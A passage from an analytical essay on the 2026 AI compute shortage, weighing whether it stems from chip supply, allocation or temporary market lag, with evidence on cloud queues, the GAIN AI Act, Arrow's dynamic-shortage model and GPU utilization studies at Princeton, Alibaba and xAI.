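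The queue at Lightning AI, a smaller cloud company, looks more like a real shortage. In April, Lightning had about 40,000 GPUs online, and about 40 customers were waiting for 400,000 more. Customers who need chips badly probably join several queues, so adding up waiting lists would count the same demand more than once. But Lightning's prices had risen by only about 25 per cent in six months, which may be too little to clear even a much shorter queue.

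Many startups now depend on their investors for access to chips. Y Combinator opened a GPU cluster for its companies in July 2026, and the investment firm Radical Ventures has a team that negotiates with cloud providers for the startups it funds. Other startups are buying hardware. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that firms that used to lease all the capacity they resell are finding it harder to get enough. A startup without a well-connected investor or the money for its own servers has fewer options, however good its idea.

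University researchers have much less compute. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Allen and Taufer worry that good ideas are "constrained not by their intellectual merit but by the institutional environment". Most of these researchers couldn't pay the going price for compute, so they are not facing a shortage in the strict sense.

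Public compute doesn't automatically reach the people who have the least. American researchers can apply for time on shared national computers, but between 2014 and 2023 about three-quarters of that time went to the most research-intensive universities. Allen and Taufer point out that applying takes staff and time, which poorer universities lack. If a government took chips from cloud companies and handed them out by application, it could end up favouring a different set of large institutions.

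How much a lack of chips harms research is also unclear. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 conference papers about large general-purpose AI models. The median paper used four GPUs. Institutions with more total computing power tended to produce more-cited work, though the number of GPUs alone was only modestly related to citations. Richer institutions also have better-known researchers, which could explain part of the link. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title from an analysis of leading language-processing conferences.

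The data are also poor. Only about one in six of the papers that Hao and colleagues reviewed stated how many GPUs the researchers had used. When the team asked researchers directly, nearly half of those it could check had used more GPUs than their papers reported. Published papers also omit the experiments that researchers never attempted because they had only four GPUs.

### Spy agencies, armed forces and cyber defenders

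Evidence about military and intelligence access is thin. Most of it comes from unnamed officials in a New York Times story, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). They said the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because they lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for chips and the facilities to run them, subject to approval by Congress, and was redirecting $800 million for faster purchases. A White House spokesman dismissed the leaks as "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but did not deny the shortfall.

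A few days later Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to congressional leaders about a "strategic compute shortage". The letter cites the same New York Times story, so it is not independent confirmation. OpenAI also sells its models to the government and would benefit if the government bought more compute to run them.

If these accounts are right, the agencies have an urgent use for suitable chips and too few of them. Competition from other users only partly explains the shortage. In earlier years the agencies did not set aside enough money for buildings that could house the new chips, which need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. Their networks are also physically separate from the public internet, and cloud companies can't quickly convert an ordinary data centre for classified work. If the NSA were given 50,000 of Meta's chips by order tomorrow, it would still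 have to find somewhere to run them.

The Pentagon has a similar problem. It asked for $29.5 billion in its 2027 budget for secure data centres and the chips to fill them, partly to stop "funding scattered clusters" of GPUs, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The wider defence plan relied on about $350 billion from a special budget bill. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that senior Republicans in Congress had cast doubt on that bill by July. Lackey's employer, Onebrief, sells planning software to the military and wants more money for AI software. Still, the budget documents support officials' account that the armed forces lack suitable facilities as well as chips.

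The cyber defenders' case is less clear. In spring 2026 about 50 organisations had access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House rejected a plan to admit roughly 70 more. Its officials believed that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, but they also had security concerns about such a dangerous tool. An Anthropic spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that OpenAI, meanwhile, offered a less capable cyber model to thousands of vetted defenders. At least some of the defenders without Mythos were therefore waiting for permission, and more chips wouldn't necessarily have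 helped them.

### Whether large users make better use of chips

Even if a few companies hold most of the chips, the chips may be well allocated, because large users may get more out of them. A rack running models for only a few users wastes most of its capacity. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation, a GB200 rack serving 87 people at a time produces about a seventh as much text as one serving 869. OpenAI can fill thousands of racks, while a startup with few customers may struggle to fill one. Concentration also helps with training, because training a leading model takes thousands of closely linked chips, and a hundred small clusters in different cities are a poor substitute.

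Customers also value what the large labs sell. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion three months later. Taking chips from Anthropic then would have cut off paying customers, some of whom were already hitting usage limits.

The reply is that these figures are for the average chip, while a sensible transfer would take chips from the least valuable uses. Large companies do have such uses. In spring 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app, partly to free compute for programming tools and business products, as The Decoder reports. OpenAI, which probably had more compute than any other developer in the world, had been using some of it for a product it was willing to drop. It moved those chips without a government rule, but to its own next priority, and a university or a hospital had no way to bid for them.

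The timing of the complaints is a bigger problem for the view that chips are in the wrong hands. The same five companies owned most of the world's compute in autumn 2025, when cloud providers were competing for Krea's business, and in spring 2026, when those providers stopped returning its calls. Demand had changed much more than ownership in those six months. Something similar happened in 2023, when Holmes and Gardizy found, in *AI Developers Stymied by Server Shortage at AWS, Microsoft, Google*, that the big cloud companies were limiting customers' access and some customers were waiting months. Customer tiers and minimum orders determine who loses out in a shortage, but they probably don't cause it, since they seem to appear when chips run short and matter much less otherwise.

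People who blame the shortage on supply can still support a rule about who gets compute first, rather than leaving allocation to cloud companies. CNAS blames chip production, but it also wants the United States to put every chip "to its highest-value use" and fears that rising costs will price out researchers. It therefore asks Congress for more money for the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers access to compute.

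### What long contracts pay for

Cloud companies have a good reason to prefer large customers who sign for years. A data centre costs billions of dollars before it earns anything, and lenders want to know who will pay to use it. After the cloud company Nebius signed a large GPU deal with Microsoft, it planned to use the contract to borrow on better terms, according to The Information. A rule that forced cloud companies to keep many of their chips for short rentals would make their income less certain and could leave them with fewer chips to rent.

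This defence works better for future chips than for existing ones. In 2026 the factories were full, so a cloud company with cheaper loans could outbid its competitors for chips but could hardly increase the number made that year. Over several years, firm commitments from customers encourage TSMC and the memory makers to build more capacity. A government could reduce the conflict by leaving signed contracts alone and reserving a small share of new capacity. Lenders would then know about the obligation before they lent.

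Long contracts can also put chips in the wrong hands by accident, because a startup has to guess years ahead how many customers it will have. On 3 December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had over-ordered. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reported that one well-known startup was reselling compute even though its own AI business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month, and that prices for multi-year rentals were slipping. Startups had complained in April that the biggest customers were taking all the chips, but by December other startups had spare chips that anyone could rent at a broker's price.

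## The view that there is no lasting shortage

A third view is that compute shortages are temporary and mostly correct themselves. As rents rise, some users give up chips they don't much need, and high profits lead manufacturers to make more. On this view, rules about who may buy first would only interfere. The startups that were trying to rent out spare servers in December 2026 fit this account. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) argues that American chip companies will do best in a free market, where they compete on price, quality and innovation.

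Recent history gives this view some support. The queues of 2023 had disappeared by autumn 2025 without any government rule about who came first, and cloud companies were competing for customers as small as Krea. However, the queues had returned by spring 2026.

### Nvidia's denial

In autumn 2025 Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make designers offer advanced chips to US buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. Nvidia opposed it. A spokesperson said the company never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist", according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Hates the GAIN AI Act*.

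Supporters of the bill thought Nvidia had already admitted the problem. In a letter to senators, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling investors in August that "Everything's sold out". The letter left out the start of his sentence. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* quotes him as saying "The buzz is, everything is sold out", which sounds more like a report of industry talk than a description of Nvidia's stock.

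A few days later, Nvidia posted a clarification on X, reproduced in TheFly's *Nvidia says rumors of sold out chips categorically false*. Nvidia said that cloud companies could rent out every H100 and H200 they had running, but that it still had "more than enough" new ones to fill every order without delay. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, made a similar point and added that a wait of some months may be normal for anyone ordering advanced chips.

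Neuffer (2025), president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, told congressional leaders that the GAIN AI Act was "not necessary" to give American buyers an adequate supply. He also thought no company could comply with it, because officials might treat the months it takes to make chips as a backlog, and a single American buyer could hold up an export indefinitely just by expressing interest. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) describes a definition of "backlog" that allows for standard delivery times, which partly answers Neuffer but leaves room to argue about what is standard. Brookings adds that foreign customers would offer less for chips if an American buyer could take over the deal at the last minute.

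ARI replied that if chips were plentiful, the bill would cost Nvidia almost nothing, because the company could serve every American buyer and then export as many chips as the bill allowed. But even with plenty of chips, Nvidia would still face the expense of paperwork and the risk of losing deals. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, argues in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* that the licensing process could even slow deliveries to American customers.

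In its denial, Nvidia promised prompt delivery of H100s and H200s, but not of the newer Blackwell chips that most large customers wanted. Howell cites a broader claim from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. Within a year, however, chips had become the main limit on new data centres, and in March 2026 Huang said that Nvidia was "going to be short".

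### Unsold chips and rising rents

Sales figures support what Nvidia said about its older chips. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tracks combined sales of new H100s and H200s outside China. Sales peaked at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024, then fell to 127,000 a year later and 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. At that point Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s, with more combined peak computing power than Epoch AI's middle estimate for all of xAI.

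Yet the median hourly price of renting an H200 across 28 cloud companies rose from about $3.20 at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 at the end of 2025. Nvidia's executives said in February 2026 that even the company's six-year-old Ampere chips were largely sold out in the cloud.

At $4.00 an hour, an H200 rented around the clock would bring in about $35,000 a year, more than the $30,000 to $34,000 that online sellers were asking for a new one. On those figures, buyers should have taken all 700,000 to rent out.

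The most likely obstacle was a lack of places to put new chips. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in, because it lacked finished buildings with power. Tunguz's *What If We Run Out of Capacity* collects this remark and similar ones. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said the same month that the company had been short of space or power, not really of chips. Hardly anyone had space and power to spare for a new H200, so the owner of one that was already running could charge more for it.

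Anyone who had somewhere to install a chip would probably have saved the space for a Blackwell, since a B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic per second as an H200. Nvidia had a backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells while the H200s sat unsold, so many buyers evidently preferred to wait. Someone renting for a month needs a chip that works now, but a buyer also has to consider what it will earn in its third and fourth years, when it will compete with much better chips.

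New cloud companies also had trouble borrowing. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* describes a circular set of requirements. Lenders want a signed customer or a guarantee from a large cloud company, customers want proof that the firm can pay deposits on the equipment, and investors want both the customer and the lender in place before they invest. Many firms do meet these requirements, but a large supply of cheap chips doesn't help them do so faster.

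The H200s may also have cost too much. IFP reports prices as low as $17,000 to $19,000 for some customers, about $27,000 for Chinese buyers and more for online buyers. Nvidia could presumably have sold more by cutting the price for everyone, though some buyers might then have cancelled Blackwell orders. The $35,000 figure is too high. It is based on a customer paying the hourly rate all year, although large customers get discounts, and it leaves out the cost of servers, electricity and staff.

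China is at most a partial explanation, because H200 sales elsewhere had already collapsed by the third quarter, months before President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales to China. By January, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of the chips, and Nvidia may have been willing to hold some stock for them.

So there was a surplus of boxed H200s but a shortage of installed ones. Neither an American right of first refusal on the boxed chips nor a larger stock of them would have done much for a startup that wanted to rent 100 GPUs the following week, because it needed chips already running in a powered building. A shortage of power explains the situation in 2025 much better than in 2026, when TSMC's wafer supply became the tighter limit and old chips should have been easier to sell.

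### Why rising prices may not end a shortage

Rents may have risen without ending the queues because demand was rising too. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, gave this explanation for why American employers in the 1950s couldn't find enough engineers and scientists even though nobody had capped salaries. In what they called a "dynamic shortage", the shortage pushes the price up, but growing demand keeps raising the price that would balance the market, so the actual price lags behind it.

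Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, works out the mathematics for many connected markets. With one market it is fairly simple. Suppose that at any given rent, demand grows by *g* chips a month. Each extra dollar on the hourly rent narrows the gap between demand and supply by *s* chips, because some users drop out and some owners find more chips to offer. For every chip of shortage, the rent rises by *k* dollars a month. If demand and supply start out equal, a shortage grows until the rising rent cancels each month's new demand. It then settles down:

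- the rent rises by *g* ÷ *s* dollars a month
- the shortage stays at *g* ÷ (*k* × *s*) chips
- the rent stays *g* ÷ (*k* × *s*²) dollars below the level that would end the shortage

For example, suppose demand grows by 10,000 chips a month, each extra dollar of rent narrows the gap between demand and supply by 50,000 chips, and the rent rises by one cent a month for every 1,000 chips of shortage. The rent eventually rises by 20 cents a month but stays 40 cents below the level at which supply would meet demand, leaving a shortage of 20,000 chips. If sellers raised the rent twice as fast for a given shortage, the shortage would settle at 10,000 chips, though the rent would still rise by 20 cents a month. If demand stopped growing, the shortage would halve about every six weeks.

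This theory helps the third view in one way, because it shows that a long shortage doesn't require a price cap or a permanent limit on production. It also gives a reason not to impose a cap, because a cap would stop the only process that is shrinking the gap. But the unfilled orders in the model are a real shortage, and they last as long as demand keeps growing.

The compute shortage is probably harder to resolve than the one in Arrow's model. Arrow assumes that demand grows by the same amount each month, but demand for AI has been multiplying each year, so the shortage could keep growing instead of leveling off. When factories are full, a higher price adds few chips, so it reduces the shortage almost entirely by lowering demand. Some sellers, such as TSMC, also deliberately hold their prices down, which in the model means a small *k* and a larger shortage.

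In Arrow's model, extra demand in one market raises prices in all connected markets, including those where demand has not increased. Someone who can't get a Blackwell chip rents an H200 instead, which may partly explain why old chips became more expensive.

Other economists doubted that there had been a shortage of engineers. Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* cites work by Blank and Stigler, who found that engineers' pay had fallen since 1939 relative to that of doctors, lawyers and factory workers. If engineers had been scarce, employers would have bid up their pay. By this test, compute is clearly scarce, because rental prices have risen even for old chips.

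### Double ordering

Order books are a less reliable sign of shortage than rents, because customers who fear a shortage order more than they need. Suppose ten companies each need 100 chips and the factory can make only 800, so it gives each company 80 per cent of its order. Next time, each company orders 125, hoping to receive 100. Orders now total 1,250, the factory can fill only 64 per cent of them, and each company receives 80 again. If the companies correct for that too, orders reach about 1,560. The true shortage is still 200 chips, but orders now exceed supply by about 760. Companies can also place the same order with two suppliers and cancel whichever is slower.

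People who expect the AI shortage to end in a glut can point to the car-chip shortage of 2021. Cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished for lack of chips that cost a few dollars, and chip customers placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting enough. Chipmakers built for the duplicate orders as well as the real ones, which led to a glut, as CNAS recounts.

Sam Altman of OpenAI gave a related warning on 16 November 2026, at an event held by the news site Semafor. He said that many companies now make AI chips, and that many of them expect to sell most of their output to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others. *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) quotes him as saying that they arrange their own supplies on the assumption that OpenAI will buy "all of their chips". *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (格隆汇, 2026), a fuller report from a Chinese financial news service,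 includes his explanation that when there was essentially one chip supplier, it could ask companies like OpenAI what they expected to need and plan from the answer. With several suppliers, the same future purchase can appear in several forecasts.

In 2021 customers exaggerated their needs. Altman was describing a different problem, in which several sellers each count the same customer, and this could happen even if OpenAI told them all the truth. The suppliers' plans overlap. Nvidia said in August that OpenAI had committed to about 12 gigawatts of its equipment through 2030, while AMD, which also counts OpenAI as a customer, expects its revenue to grow by more than 80 per cent in 2027. Some of this expected demand may be the same data centre counted twice. But the full order books at Micron, which makes memory, and Coherent, which makes optical parts, are not double counting in the same way,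 because a data centre needs both products as well as AI chips.

Altman had a motive for saying this, because a buyer who reminds suppliers that he has alternatives may get a better price. He also said that underlying demand was solid. About two weeks earlier, in a podcast interview reported in The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*, he had called the market "very supply constrained". The two remarks are compatible, because chips can be short today while suppliers overestimate how many they will sell in 2028. TSMC may notice some of the duplication, since it makes chips for both Nvidia and AMD and inspects the data centres where the chips are meant to go.

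If Altman is right, forecasts that the shortage will last until 2030 are too pessimistic, and a government that pays for new factories now could be adding to the next glut. Buyers who need chips this month would still face a shortage, because cancelling an order for 2028 doesn't free any capacity today.

### How long a temporary shortage can last

CNAS agrees with the third view that market forces will eventually bring supply into line with demand, but expects this to take years because fabs take so long to build. In February 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said there would be "no relief until 2028", a remark that Tunguz also quotes. A wait of two or three years can remove most of the value of an urgent project. If a project is worth $16 million today and loses half its value with every six months of delay, it will be worth $1 million after two years and $250,000 after three. The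 car-chip shortage was also temporary, but it cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021 alone.

Believers in the third view can answer that an urgent user doesn't have to wait for new factories, because chips are always available at some price. A bank or a large AI lab can pay that price, but a hospital or a university research group may never be able to, and for them letting the market work means waiting until rental prices fall. If the worry is only that they lack money, a government could give them some and leave the rest of the market alone, but it would have to act quickly. Congress debated the GAIN AI Act through the autumn of 2025 without passing it, and by the following spring the market Nvidia had described, with new chips ready for every order, had largely disappeared.

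## How much computing power sits idle

The three views disagree first about idle chips. If much of the world's compute sits idle, the case for blaming allocation is much stronger, because users with urgent needs could have that compute without waiting for a new factory. People who blame supply can reply that most idle time is a normal part of running computers. Those who see no lasting shortage expect owners to rent out idle chips rather than keep paying for them.

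Published utilization figures run from 5 per cent to 93 per cent, mostly because they measure different things. A chip may be bought but not installed, installed but without a customer, reserved by a customer who isn't using it, or running a program that needs only a small part of it.

These losses multiply. Suppose a cloud company has bought 100 chips and installed 80. Customers have reserved 90 per cent of those, or 72. The reserved chips run programs 60 per cent of the time, and the programs use 30 per cent of a chip's capacity. The 100 chips then do the work of about 13 running constantly at full capacity. The company can truthfully say that 90 per cent of its installed chips are taken, even though 87 per cent of the computing power it bought is unused.

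Installed chips with no customer were probably rare in 2026, apart from those in some half-empty data centres in China. Elsewhere, cloud companies had largely rented out even Nvidia's six-year-old Ampere chips. Most idle chips were therefore either not yet installed or already held by customers.

### Chips waiting for installation

Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 12 to 16 million were running. Fast growth produces a gap of this size even when nobody is slow to install chips. If the total sold grows by a factor *G* each year and a chip takes *L* years to start running after it is sold, the share of sold chips not yet running is 1 − *G*^(−*L*). At 2.6-fold annual growth, a three-month delay leaves 21 per cent of all chips waiting, and a six-month delay leaves 38 per cent.

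Nvidia's Jensen Huang has given a much longer delay. HotHardware's *Anthropic Leases SpaceXAI’s 220,000 NVIDIA GPU Colossus Cluster in Surprise Partnership* quotes him as saying that a supercomputer normally takes three years to plan and another year to get working once the equipment arrives. He was praising xAI, which he said had done it in 19 days. A year can't be the average delay for all chips, because then only about 7.7 million H100-equivalents would have been running at the end of 2025, when five AI developers alone had about 6.1 million. Huang probably meant the time until every part of a very large machine works.

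Shortening the average delay by one month would mean about 8 per cent more compute in use at any given time. Shortening it depends on electricians, cooling equipment and grid connections rather than on who gets chips first.

### Why a nearly idle chip can read 100 per cent

Most people use a program called nvidia-smi to check how busy an Nvidia chip is. It displays a utilization percentage, which is the share of time the chip was running anything at all. But a chip contains many small processors, called streaming multiprocessors. Nvidia's A100 has 108, and a program that keeps one busy and leaves the other 107 idle can still produce a reading of 100 per cent.

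In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) ran an endless loop on different numbers of multiprocessors and compared the readings from nvidia-smi with those from a more detailed Nvidia tool that tracks how many multiprocessors are active. They showed that an owner who relies on nvidia-smi may believe a nearly idle cluster is full.

### Queues beside idle processors

Sheinberg and her or his colleagues' setting was a research cluster at Princeton University with 319 A100s.

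Sheinberg and colleagues monitored a shared computing cluster for ten days in autumn 2024, while 150 people from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs. On average the jobs used 29 per cent of the cluster's computing capacity and 16 per cent of its chip memory. Yet the median wait was two days for jobs that needed several chips and nearly two hours for jobs that needed only one.

Every job got at least one whole chip, and most jobs were too small to fill it. Half of the jobs kept fewer than 5 per cent of the multiprocessors busy on average. This was a bigger problem than jobs that never used their chip, which took up less than 3 per cent of reserved time. Only about a fifth of users' guesses about how long their jobs would run came within a factor of two of the actual time, so the scheduling software could not fit jobs together well. Chemists and chemical engineers took about 61 per cent of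 the reserved time and computer scientists under 5 per cent, so the cluster is a better guide to university science than to AI training.

Fixed quotas can leave even more computing power idle. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports on a week of monitoring at a 219-chip university cluster that its managers had divided into 12 parts, each with a fixed monthly quota. Compute utilization averaged 19.8 per cent. Groups submitted jobs in daytime bursts that hit their quota limits, then left their chips idle until the next burst. Short jobs typically ran for less than 30 minutes but waited a median of 47 minutes to start.

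Wang and colleagues then designed a scheduler that lets groups borrow one another's idle chips and reclaim them on demand. It also predicts how long jobs will take and puts compatible jobs on the same chip. In simulation it reached 71 per cent utilization, compared with about 55 per cent for the best rival scheduler they tested on the same jobs. Most of the simulated jobs came from a different cluster, so the 71 per cent is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 19.8 per cent.

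Chips sit idle some of the time even during long jobs. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports second-by-second measurements of 756 chips in an academic cluster over 31 days in February and March 2026. In jobs of two hours or more, the chips were active for 61 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent they had no program loaded, in some cases because the job was still downloading a large AI model. For the remaining 15 per cent a program was loaded but did almost nothing, often after a data transfer. Some of these pauses lasted about ten seconds, too short to lend the chip to anyone else.

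### Idle chips inside companies

The most detailed company evidence comes from Alibaba, the Chinese internet group. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed six months of records from 155,410 chips that 81 Alibaba departments share. Jobs with guaranteed access occupied only 68 per cent of the chips on average, despite high demand.

Chips sit idle partly because of fragmentation, meaning they are in the wrong places or combinations for the jobs that need them. A two-chip job on an eight-chip server leaves six chips free, but a job that needs all eight can't use them. Another server may have free AI chips but no ordinary processors left to prepare their data. Large jobs also need chips that are close together on the network. At one point the cluster had enough idle A100s for eight 128-chip jobs, but it could not place even one if all the job's chips had to share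 a network switch.

Fragmentation mostly hurts large users, such as AI labs. About 5 per cent of the idle chips were unusable for a job that needed one chip and eight ordinary processor cores, compared with 28 per cent for a job that needed eight chips and 128 cores.

The departments also reserve spare chips for busy hours, equipment failures and special events. Alibaba pays them a rebate to put these chips on standby, and cheaper jobs run on them until the department wants them back. With these jobs included, the share of chips assigned to a job rose from 68 to 93 per cent.

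A chip may be mostly idle even when it is assigned to a job. Among the services that answer users live, which make up more than half of the workload, the median job kept only 6 per cent of its multiprocessors busy. Some of this idle capacity can't be used. Generative AI services used 5 per cent of the multiprocessors but filled 94 per cent of the memory, so a second large model would not fit. Smaller, older models left most of the multiprocessors and memory free, but departments rarely share chips because one job can slow another down.

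*Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) found in the same records that 52.7 per cent of job runs held chips without ever becoming ready to compute. This figure counts every run equally, whether it lasted a few minutes or several weeks, so it doesn't measure the share of chip time lost. About 92 per cent of training runs became ready, compared with 42 per cent of batch jobs that run finished models. When Zhang and Liao replayed the records and gave priority to the jobs most likely to start, the share of chips tied up by failed starts fell from 44 to 27 per cent. They assumed that a job's place in the queue doesn't affect whether it starts.

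The lowest widely cited figure for average GPU utilization is 5 per cent, from Cast AI (2026), a company that sells software for cutting cloud waste. It measured clusters, which are groups of servers, that companies rent from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and manage with Kubernetes software. Zhang and Liao put the number of these clusters at more than 23,000. That count includes clusters that mainly use ordinary processors, so it is a poor guide to how many AI chips were in the sample. Cast AI took its readings before the companies switched on its automation, and companies that sign up for a waste-cutting service probably waste more than most. One cluster of 136 H200s sustained 49 per cent utilization.

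Average utilization is 5 per cent if 20 chips each run at 5 per cent of capacity, or if one runs at full capacity and the other 19 do nothing. A figure of 5 per cent therefore doesn't establish the claim in the title of Sherman's article that 95 per cent of chips sit idle. An owner could hand over 19 chips without disturbing anyone only in the second case.

### The leading AI labs

Leading labs use a stricter measure, model FLOPs utilization, which compares the arithmetic a model needs with the most the chips could theoretically do in the same time. Even a well-run lab stays far below 100 per cent, because chips wait for data and for one another.

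In spring 2026 xAI's figure was about 11 per cent, according to The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, which cites a person who saw an internal memo. A researcher at a rival lab called that very low but said that most competitors struggled to pass 40 per cent. xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia chips. At 40 per cent they would have done 3.6 times as much work, as if xAI had added another 1.3 million chips running at 11 per cent. But that unused capacity could not have been handed to another user, such as a hospital. xAI's engineers would have to write better software to recover it, and xAI would then have the first use of it.

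Training also comes in bursts, since researchers stop to study each result before starting the next run. The Information adds that serving finished models to customers is steadier. Alibaba's 6 per cent seems to contradict this, but most of its live services run recommendation models and similar software, and it holds chips back for busy periods. A lab whose customers keep hitting usage limits has less reason to do so.

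Figures from the leading labs cover less than half of the world's compute, if Epoch AI's estimate of their share is right. The lack of data on how heavily the rest is used is one of the largest gaps in the evidence.

| Chips studied | What the figure measures | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 319, Princeton | Computing capacity in use | 29% | Sheinberg and colleagues |
| 219, university with quotas | Computing capacity in use | 19.8% | Wang and colleagues |
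| 756, academic cluster | Time active, in jobs of two hours or more | 61% | Lei and colleagues |
| 155,410, Alibaba | Chips assigned to a job | 93% | Li and colleagues |
| Alibaba's live services | Multiprocessors busy, median | 6% | Li and colleagues |
| Companies' rented clusters | Average GPU utilization | 5% | Cast AI |
| About 500,000, xAI | Arithmetic as a share of the peak | 11% | The Information |

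### Why owners keep chips they are not using

Some chips sit idle because users keep them reserved for convenience. *NotebookOS* (Carver, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines records from the summer of 2021 at Adobe, where programmers reserved chips for interactive sessions. The chips were idle more than 81 per cent of the time. People spent most of a session writing and correcting code, which needs no AI chip, and many users of such systems leave sessions open to avoid the trouble of closing them. The records predate the AI boom, so chips can sit idle even when nobody fears a shortage.

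A shortage gives companies a better reason to keep idle chips. Cast AI's president, Laurent Gil, writes that "releasing capacity you might not get back feels riskier than overpaying". Whether keeping a chip makes sense depends on how long a replacement would take to get. Suppose a company rents a chip for $3 an hour, or about $2,200 a month, and has no work for it this month. Giving it up would save $2,200, but there is an even chance that the company will need it again next month, and each month without it would then cost $2,200 in lost profit. If a replacement takes one month to get, the expected loss is $1,100, and the company should give the chip up. If a replacement takes four months, the expected loss is $4,400, and the company should keep it.

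When the queue for chips grows, companies have more reason to keep idle ones, which makes the queue longer still. Rising rents add to this reason, because a company that gives up an old contract may have to pay more for the next one. A company that has signed for a full year also saves nothing by giving up a chip early, unless its contract allows subletting.

Owners have more reason to lend a chip if they can be sure of getting it back. At Alibaba, a borrower's job leaves within 13 seconds on average, and the software forces it out after a minute. With a wait that short, even a small rebate makes lending worthwhile. A contract can also let an owner reclaim its chips, though more slowly. Either side can end Anthropic's rental of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre with 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

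### How much another user could have, and how soon

That deal is also the best test of how fast a large block of chips can move from one company to another. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it expected to have the site's chips within the month, Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using the site by 1 June. The site held about 1.4 per cent of the compute running worldwide that spring. Customers on most paid plans benefited on the day of the announcement, when Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on its programming tool, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

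SpaceX, which now owns xAI, described the arrangement in its filing for a stock market listing as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity". The site's mix of chip types made it inefficient for training xAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, but Anthropic could use it to run finished ones. Chips poorly suited to one job can evidently be valuable for another. But Anthropic was a rival lab with billions of dollars to spend, and no government had asked whether its need was urgent.

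Renting out a whole building also avoids most of the data security worries that come with lending chips one at a time. An AI lab won't want a competitor's programs running beside its unreleased model, and a hospital may not be allowed to send patient records to a stranger's server. Lending is far easier between Alibaba's departments because they all belong to one company. Among the companies in Cast AI's sample, fewer than 2 per cent of GPUs ran on interruptible terms in 2025, largely because cloud companies offered so few on those terms.

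Alibaba's rise from 68 to 93 per cent therefore looks like an upper limit on what lending could achieve elsewhere. If other owners achieved half that increase, about 12 per cent of installed chips would become available to others. This is a rough guess because Alibaba's records leave out the training of its largest models. Setting up such a system across many companies would probably take months or longer. Better software could get more out of chips that run at a fraction of their capacity, but most of that gain would go to their present users.

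Even the full Alibaba gain would ease the general shortage only briefly. It would put 37 per cent more chips to work, a one-time increase equal to about four months of growth in the world's stock of chips at its recent rate.

Urgent needs are easier to meet. One per cent of the compute running in March 2026 would have more than covered the 10,000 university researchers in the earlier example. But borrowed chips suit work that can stop at a minute's notice, and an emergency forecast can't. A cloud company could solve this by moving its interruptible jobs onto borrowed chips and giving the urgent user the guaranteed ones.

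## Whether the highest bidder has the most urgent use

Even if owners lent out every idle chip they could, someone would still have to choose who got them. In a market, they usually go to the highest bidder. People who blame the shortage on allocation object that the highest bidder may simply be the richest. Those who see no lasting shortage answer that what buyers will give up to get a chip is the best test of who needs it. Economists have had the same argument about food, housing and medical care, and have used models to work out fairly precisely when each side is right.

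### The case for price

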